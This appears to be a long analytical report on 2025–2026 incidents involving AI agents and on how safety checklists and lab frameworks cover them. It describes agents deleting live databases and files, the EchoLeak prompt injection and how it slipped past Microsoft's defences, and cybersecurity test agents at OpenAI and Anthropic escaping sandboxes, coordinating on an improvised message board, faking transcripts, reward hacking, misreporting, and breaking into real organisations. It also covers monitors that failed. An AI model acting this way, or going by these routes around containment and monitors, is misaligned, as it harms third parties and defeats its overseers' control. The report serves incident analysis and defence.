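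The third disagreement is about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or one environment, but admits that the set-up process didn't make this choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Customers' web domains normally point to the live system, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to the live environment. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

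Several checklist items apply here, including OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse. *Safety checklist template* requires that an agent be unable to read its own keys, but this key belonged to a different job, so a team could have ticked that item and still left the key in the file. The template's limit on outside addresses would have stopped the call, unless the agent needed Railway's address for its ordinary work, which is quite likely. A rule that a person must approve deletions would have helped only if software enforced it on raw web requests as well as on the agent's official tools.

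Railway was better placed than PocketOS to prevent the loss. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which agents use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. An agent could still delete a volume by mistake, but the result would be a short outage instead of a weekend of lost bookings. The delay also works without anyone having to predict how the agent will go wrong.

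### Accidents in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes users around the world losing files and entire databases. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI gave a narrower account, writing that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found a common pattern (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder on many computers, at a temporary folder. It then mistakenly deleted the user's personal folder.

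Most of these users had given Codex full access to their computers and were running it without its sandbox or automatic review. Shumer, one of the people who complained, acknowledged using full-access mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. A sandbox that let the agent write only to the project folder would have prevented losses outside that folder. Codex already had a sandbox, so the checklist item for these users would have been to leave it on.

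Later that month, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The developer had asked it to rework some comparison pages and allowed it to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure using a "shadow" database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow database.

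The tool reset all 22 tables, including those holding users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because they weren't in the outdated files the tool used for rebuilding. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources restored much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

Antipov recommends human confirmation for commands like this one, but the reviewer would have seen a request to run a "diff", which sounds as if it only reads data. A read-only account would have prevented the reset, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing the database's structure, which was part of the job. A separate test database would have let the agent do that work while protecting the live data.

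A case from September shows what happens when recovery fails. A developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test environment. The evidence is thin, because TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated links to other folders as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, and because that history was on the same machine, there was no remote copy to restore.

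In October, the producers of a Swedish television competition had to edit a whole season again from raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites sources who told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor", while the programme director blamed a failed backup system. A working backup would have saved months of editing, no matter who or what deleted the season. All four short checklists omit a tested backup in a separate place, which would have limited the damage in every accident described so far.

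### The email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security published an attack on it called EchoLeak. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open a link or attachment. The attacker only had to send an email and wait for the employee to ask Copilot about a related subject.

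Copilot's search would then pull the attacker's email into the prompt alongside the company's own documents. The email contained instructions for the model to take the most sensitive information available to it and add it to an image's web address. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser would try to load the image, which would send the information out.

Microsoft had defences against each part of this, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier looked for prompt injections, so they worded the email as instructions to its human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but missed those written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch a page from any address.

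Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the details were published. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and although the researchers showed what an attacker could have done, nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaw.

OWASP files this kind of attack under agent goal hijack, and most of the controls it recommends there were already in place in some form. Willison's lethal trifecta describes the problem better. Copilot combined private data, email from strangers and a way to send data out, and closing that last channel would have prevented the theft. A gate that checked only tool calls would have missed the attack, because the information left through the displayed answer. Customers could do little about this, since Microsoft controlled how Copilot displayed its answers.

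### The tampered Amazon Q extension

By July 2025, programmers had installed the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code nearly a million times. That month, an attacker obtained a token in Amazon's build process that had more permissions than the process needed, and used it to add code to the extension. Amazon released the tampered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

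The added code was meant to start the agent on the user's machine without any request from the user and with its approval prompts turned off. The agent's instructions were to return the machine to a near-factory state by deleting files, and to delete the user's cloud resources. The agent could reach whatever the user could, which for many professional developers includes their company's cloud account.

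Outside researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, six days after the release. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and published a clean version the next day. It said the harmful code had failed to run because of a syntax error and that no customer resources had been affected. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the defect was a deliberate warning about Amazon's security. In either case, the defect prevented the damage, rather than any control on the users' side.

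The main control for users, listed in OWASP's supply chain entry, is to pin each outside component to an exact version. This would have protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version of the extension, but someone who first installed it that week would have pinned the tampered one. Waiting a week before accepting updates would have worked better in this case, though it also delays urgent security fixes. Narrow cloud credentials and a sandbox would only have limited the harm. Amazon could have prevented the attack by giving the build token fewer permissions.

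### No case reached a lab's threshold

None of these cases comes close to the labs' severity floors. The tampered extension had the greatest potential for damage because so many people had installed it. But even if the code had worked on a million machines, the damage would have had to average about $200,000 per machine to reach $200 billion.

GPT-5.6 had a High rating when it deleted users' files, but the rating was for its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers unwanted deletion in ordinary safety tests, which are separate from the ratings. It also warns that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. So OpenAI had found a relevant weakness and published it when it released the model, but its framework didn't require fixing the weakness before release.

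### Cyera's collection

Single cases can't show which accidents are common. Halamish and Tokarev, of the security company Cyera, made the largest attempt to find out in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026). They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases that mattered to businesses. In 188 of them, an autonomous system did direct harm without any attacker.

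Deletion was the largest group, with 65 cases, mostly involving coding agents that ran without asking for confirmation. Another 30 cases were disruptions to services or physical systems, including a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services cost-analysis tool after an agent decided to delete and recreate part of a live environment. In 23 cases the agent quietly corrupted information, for example by faking test results, and in 19 it lost or wasted money. The remaining cases were 59 failures of access control and 22 leaks of data or secrets.

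These categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some of the entries are also doubtful. The collection includes three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. All three could be real, but they seem more likely to be versions of one story. A leak of customer records from Sears seems to have come from a badly configured database, not from an agent's actions. The report also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, though Railway had announced a month earlier that it had recovered everything.

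Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but more users would produce more accidents even if each agent became safer. Press interest probably grew too, and people are more likely to post about an accident once others have done so.

Cyera also has a commercial interest in the report's findings. It sells data loss prevention and tools for finding and securing sensitive data, and the report concludes that companies must apply these kinds of controls to agents. Two months later, the company published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series on well-meaning agents that cause harm, to accompany the launch of a product called Agent Guardian. Many of the cases can still be checked because they link to public reports. The collection is good evidence that agents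 often cause harm without an attacker and that deletion is a common form of that harm, but its exact counts are much less trustworthy.

### Is this only hindsight?

After the PocketOS accident, it is easy to see that the token should have had less authority. It would have been harder to spot beforehand, because a company has hundreds of tokens and files, and most of them never cause trouble. Some of the checklists were also published after these accidents and drew on them. Malandrino discusses Replit, for example, so the checklist unsurprisingly covers what went wrong there. A fairer test is whether the advice existed before the accidents. Advice on the main controls did, since least privilege and separate test databases are much older than AI agents. Advice about shadow databases or links between folders would have been much harder to find in time.

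The lack of a denominator is a more serious problem. If 95% of deployments gave the agent write access to live data, about 95% of accidents would involve such access even if it made no difference to the risk. Nobody knows the real figure, or how many deployments ran without harm. A Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. But that figure counts organisations rather than deployments, exceeding a permission often does no damage, and Zenity sells agent security.

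Even without the missing figure, we can tell that some controls work. An account without permission to delete a table can't delete it, for example. But the figure matters for deciding which controls are worth their cost. For the 40-person company, whose $20 million value depends on its database, even a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal deletion each year is an expected loss of $200 a year. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that justifies spending an hour on a read-only account. An hour of human approvals every working day would cost about $25,000 a year. Even if the approver caught every mistake, that would be worth it only if the yearly risk were above about one in 800.

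### When the agent ignores its instructions

The deployers' settings don't fully explain these failures, because some of the agents also did what they had been told not to do. Replit's agent had clear orders to change nothing. Crane had written safety rules for the PocketOS agent, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one. The rule it quoted was about destructive commands in `git`, a tool for managing versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes. But a careful employee would have understood that the rule's purpose also applied to deleting a database.

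A model's training affects how often this happens. OpenAI gave earlier models extra prompts telling them to be cautious about overwriting data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without those prompts and to act more independently. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on completing tasks without overwriting anything. This small difference in test scores doesn't explain the `$HOME` deletions, but it shows that the lab makes training choices that a deployer can't see or reverse.

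One of OpenAI's internal cases shows why permissions alone can't prevent every mistake. A user approved the removal of three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their workspaces, possibly along with unsaved work. The job required permission to delete machines, so a read-only account would have made it impossible. A gate could have limited the permission to the three names the user had approved, but few companies write rules that specific for every task. Without such a rule, the user relied on the model to stop and ask.

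Training also affects what happens after a mistake. Claude Opus 5 reported the destroyed database within minutes, and its developer could start recovering the data. Replit's agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he nearly believed it. A deployer can guard against false reports by keeping logs and backups that don't depend on the agent, but only the lab can train the model to report mistakes accurately.

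## What went wrong when the labs ran agents themselves?

AI labs deploy agents too, running them by the tens of thousands in training and testing, and they have security teams the 40-person company could never afford. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### The test that OpenAI was running

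The larger incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI uses the benchmark to measure how well its models can attack software, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. In July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and work well with other agents.

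According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company tried to isolate the agents by running each one in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. The agents still had to install software packages, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch material from outside the network, and many of the agents' jobs shared one login for it.

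OpenAI also let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining what had happened. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers the agents' conduct up to 13 July but not OpenAI's safeguards or response. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. METR's counts of agents and messages can be checked against a copy of what the agents wrote, but its account of their motives depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation.

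### From May to July

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing data file and guessed that agents elsewhere might have it. It left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using what they had learned from these notes. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

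On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic took Artifactory offline late on 4 July.

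This time the responders discovered that agents had administrator control. They replaced the service with a rebuilt copy, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

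Within a day, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service and set up new message boards. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The credentials were exposed in a public dataset, and the agent posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined credentials like these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its live servers. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out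 on 13 July.

OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was under way. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The discovery followed from an alert on 19 July that agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

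### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR notes that the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents that were trained to persist, and had the budget to work for days, had little left to try on such tasks except cheating.

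Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by calculating the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had found the flag. OpenAI wasn't running this check, yet hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it.

METR concludes that this search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR's explanation seems better because the agents already had the flags, though individual agents may have had different aims. METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

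OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests where these habits came from. It found reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the environment where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full reward. During one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. The rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

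Some agents also tampered with the record of their actions. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false output appeared in what METR took to be the real transcripts. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record, but neither OpenAI nor METR establishes that. For deployers, the case strengthens Malandrino's advice to log tool calls somewhere the agent can't reach.

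### Which causes a checklist would have covered

The shared login is the most familiar mistake, and OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse covers it. In June, agents used it as the starting point for gaining administrator control. OpenAI had removed it from new jobs before the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents still built a larger message board than before, because they could leave messages with just the basic ability to install packages. Separate logins would have made it easier to trace which agent did what, but they wouldn't have prevented the attack by themselves.

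The package service mattered more, because it could fetch things from the internet for sandboxes that OpenAI had otherwise cut off from it. As Anthropic's engineers had learned, allowing access to an address allows everything that can be done through it. *Safety checklist template* includes a limit on outside addresses, but a team with OpenAI's set-up could have ticked that item in good faith, since no sandbox had a direct connection. The item works only if whoever checks it also asks what each permitted service can reach.

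The decision of 27 June was probably the most damaging mistake. Agents had controlled Artifactory for less than a day, and the responders had already found the message board. Stopping a test run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result, which is far less than a business loses by switching off a live product. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and it plans to settle who may pause or end an activity when agents misbehave. Three of the four short checklists already include a stop switch, and *Safety checklist template* also includes a named owner. People at OpenAI could stop the run, but nobody had a clear duty to do so when the evidence was ambiguous.

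Some of what happened on 19 July was also ordinary. One group of agents used a recent, publicly known flaw in the operating system that a timely patch would have fixed. Another group regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, although OpenAI did not yet know that the earlier agents had stolen those keys.

Other causes are much harder to put on a checklist. The agents found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about, so no update existed to fix them. A deployer can still add layers of defense, so that an agent that exploits one flaw meets another barrier. But a layer helps only if it fails independently of the others, and at OpenAI several layers depended on the package service.

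The agents' cooperation was the least predictable part. OWASP's entry on communication between agents assumes that the deployer has set up a channel and needs to protect it from impostors. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other, but they made a channel out of a service for installing software packages. By 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some were signing their messages cryptographically. OWASP recommends signed messages to keep a group of agents trustworthy, but here they made an unauthorised group better organised. Giving each agent its own copy of the package service would have removed the channel even if nobody had foreseen it, at some expense with tens of thousands of agents running.

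In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the incident was mainly about containment and that cybersecurity fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. This is right about the package service and the decision in June, but it fits the first weeks of the incident less well. OpenAI responded conventionally to the break-in it found on 5 July, by rebuilding the service, changing access and reporting the flaw, but the agents got out again within about a day of the tests restarting.

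### What OpenAI tested afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from an OpenAI product (called ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another) instead of the short generic instructions used for research models. OpenAI also applied Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions, to some of the runs from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI reports that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

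These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a test designed in advance. OpenAI knew what the agents had done and acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding such behaviour. A monitor adjusted after an incident will usually detect that incident. As Liu found with the classifier PIGuard, success on familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, and with tens of thousands of agents running, even a low rate could hide the real alert among false ones. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, an alert reached the right people and they correctly identified the test behind it, but the run continued. Even if the monitor had paged staff a day early, whether they stopped the agents in time would have depended on the rules they were working under.

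OpenAI does not name the model it tested when it found the 100-fold reduction. It had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, and METR was told that OpenAI's researchers could no longer query it, so the experiments may well have used another model. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent, so it might respond less to a cautious instruction than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

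Even a reduction of that size might not have prevented the attack, because one agent started the main message board and one found the 14 credentials. If the reduction had applied equally to the board, about 12 agents would have used it instead of 1,200. They would have achieved much less, because many of the group's results depended on large numbers of agents, some of which sacrificed their own tasks to run risky experiments for the rest.

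The instructions that improved the results in this test are part of OpenAI's products, as is the harness. If the 40-person company builds its own harness around the same model, it may get the lab's classifiers but not those instructions, unless it writes similar ones.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. The earliest was in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the access.

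Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online, so no model had to break out to reach the internet. Neither company knew this, though someone could have found out by trying to open a web page from inside the test.

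In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in and took credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but kept going.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python programmers use. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped.

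Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task because the target was unreachable, and had then broken into third parties' systems. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

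### A change of explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they could reasonably mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic changed its view in a fuller assessment in September. It now thought it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that the models had shown two faults: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

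The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's re-runs of Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, which varied the evidence that the environment was real. When that evidence was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs from the incident, without the earlier transcript, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete.

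In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the research model, its most recent, had stopped by itself. But when the researchers re-ran the model from the point where it stopped, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate independently, but the September assessment is the company's own.

Both the model's judgement and the test environment were at fault. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A model with better judgement would have stopped sooner, and a sealed network would have kept the model from affecting outside systems whatever its judgement. For a small company, sealing the network is far easier than improving the model's judgement.

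### Which monitors would have caught Claude

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The results are more informative than OpenAI's because some of the monitors were built for other purposes and some failed.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitor for sandbox escapes, built after the incidents | Caught | Caught | Caught |
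| Cyber classifiers from Anthropic's released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly missed |
| Review of written reasoning after the run | Caught | Missed | Caught |

Anthropic designed the live monitor with these failures in mind, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's tests. The classifiers had a perfect score, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), probably because the instructions described an attack. They would have blocked a legitimate test just as quickly. Anthropic therefore scored the models' actions separately, and the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. This is good evidence that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack, but it doesn't help a lab that needs to test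 a model's attacking ability.

Auto mode is the most relevant to ordinary deployers because Claude Code users can switch it on. It checks each proposed action, unless the user has already allowed that kind, and tells the agent when it refuses one. The agent can then try something else. Auto mode would have stopped Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but would have let through most of what the research model did.

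The review of written reasoning missed the most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this as true. Chain-of-thought monitoring looks so effective at OpenAI because the agents there wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer. It works much less well on a model that has wrongly concluded that its actions are harmless. Auto mode caught Mythos 5 but missed the research model, which the review of reasoning caught, so a lab that ran both would have caught all three.

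### The October report

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of smaller problems, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It got round restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for opening web pages. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies.

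Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These smaller cases are closer to what a deployer might see, because some occurred in the company's everyday use of Claude and none of the four categories requires an instruction to attack anything. The link-shortening case shows how an agent can get around a list of permitted addresses. A shortened link redirects to another address, so if the list includes a link-shortening service and the rule checks only the first address, the agent can go almost anywhere. The 40-person company should check where a request ends up, or leave such services off its list.

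### Tests without the usual safeguards

Most of the break-ins happened in tests that exist to make models safer. The labs' frameworks depend on knowing what a model can do at its most dangerous, and a test with the safeguards on would partly measure the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the Claude models ran without their usual cyber protections because pre-release evaluations are meant to test models that way. So the labs removed the protections customers get and relied on the test environment to contain the models.

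The labs gave those walls too little attention. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work and monitored research jobs much less. Anthropic had also built up monitoring of its coding agents, but concedes that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Both labs watched agents that could damage the labs' own code more closely than agents that had been told to attack something and had no safeguards.

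The rates from these tests don't apply directly to ordinary work. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but those models had instructions to break into a target. Cyber tests also reward persistence and unusual methods, and a lab repeats them thousands of times, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

One of Anthropic's own experiments makes that less certain. It simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs. The newer models did better, with Claude Opus 5 trying in 15% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models, and we don't know how often such jobs arise in practice, but they can arise at the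 40-person company. For example, a customer may report a bug that the support agent can't fix with a read-only account. The agent's instructions should tell it to stop and hand over the ticket when that happens.

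## Which failures does each approach miss, and why?

The support company can tell its agent to stop at a restriction, but whether the agent obeys depends partly on the model. Responsibility for such failures falls between the deployer's checklist and the lab's framework. Of twelve ways an agent can go wrong, the agentic list from OWASP (2025) fully covers four, and the labs' frameworks fully cover two others.

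A failure counts as covered if the document names it and sets out a response, and as partly covered if the document deals with only one form of it or leaves the response open. The marks for the labs are based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the most rule-like of the three.

| Failure | OWASP agentic list | Lab frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental destruction | Covered: tool misuse (ASI02), with approval before deletions | Absent: below the floor for severe harm |
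| Prompt injection | Covered: agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Absent: the named threats are a malicious user and a misaligned model |
| Excess credentials | Covered: identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Partly: "restricted permissions" can count as a safeguard |
| Poisoned tools | Covered: supply chain (ASI04) | Absent: no clause on tools from third parties |
| Misuse for mass harm | Absent: no entry on users who want weapons | Covered: High and Critical thresholds |
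| Theft of model weights | Absent: the entries concern applications | Covered: security controls from High upwards |
| A model working around a restriction | Partly: rogue agents (ASI10), once the behaviour has begun | Partly: "Undermining Safeguards", a research category |
| Agents coordinating unasked | Partly: collusion under ASI10; ASI07 protects intended channels | Partly: only "colluding with oversight models" |
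| Many small harms adding up | Absent: cascading failures (ASI08) spread through connected systems | Absent: harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy |
| Drift through memory | Partly: planted text (ASI06) and drifting goals (ASI10) | Absent: no clause on what an agent stores after release |
| Different behaviour under test | Partly: hidden aims under ASI10 | Partly: "Sandbagging", a research category |
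| Abilities added by the deployer's tools | Partly: limits on each tool (ASI02) | Partly: tests use the best available harness |

Some of these marks are close calls, and comparisons like this tend to favour whoever makes them. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated several security frameworks on seven dimensions and gave Cisco's own full marks on all seven. They gave OWASP's work only partial marks for supply chains and for agents working together, though the agentic list published the same month has an entry for each. They also found that OWASP does not cover harmful content, which fits the "absent" mark for misuse.

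### Five differences behind the pattern

Practitioners use checklists to assess a deployment, while labs use frameworks to assess a model. A lab can't check credentials and third-party tools before release because they are added only when someone deploys the model. OpenAI does reapply its framework after a significant change in how customers can use a model, such as when it first allows them to fine-tune it. But it won't reassess anything if the support company connects its agent to the billing system. A company that rents a model never holds the weights, so it doesn't need a checklist item about guarding them.

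The severity floor accounts for more of the gaps. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention. This is reasonable for a rule that can halt a model's development, since no lab should stop training because one company lost a database table. OWASP's list has no such floor, but it mostly covers harm to the organisation running the agent and its users. If a customer got the support agent to help plan an attack on somebody else, the company's own systems might be unharmed and the agent might still pass every item on its checklist.

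The two documents also differ in the sources of harm they address. In most of OWASP's entries, an outsider attacks the agent and the user is a victim. OpenAI plans for a malicious user or a misaligned model. The stranger who sends a malicious ticket fits neither of OpenAI's categories, because the company renting the model is honest and the model is following text that it has mistaken for instructions. Ordinary accidents don't fit them well either. A model that points a delete command at the wrong folder may just have made a mistake, and 188 of Cyera's cases involved no attacker.

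Memory gets so little attention because of when reviews happen. A lab does most of its review before release, and OpenAI has been adding earlier checks. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would help with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside the lab, but it would do little about a support agent that saves a misleading note five months after launch. By then the deployer has usually finished its checklist review too, unless someone has scheduled another.

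Finally, each party can act only on what it controls. Only the lab can retrain a closed model, and only the deployer can take away the agent's database key. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, the services that host and run models, deployers, and users to secure the systems they control. This division is sensible, but in the PocketOS incident it leaves out Railway, the database host best placed to prevent the loss.

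### Small harms that nobody adds up

The same mistake at 10,000 unconnected companies is the only row of the table with "absent" in both columns. OWASP's cut-offs don't help because they interrupt chains of failures, and these failures are separate. OpenAI's framework excludes most such harm because the victims can usually recover.

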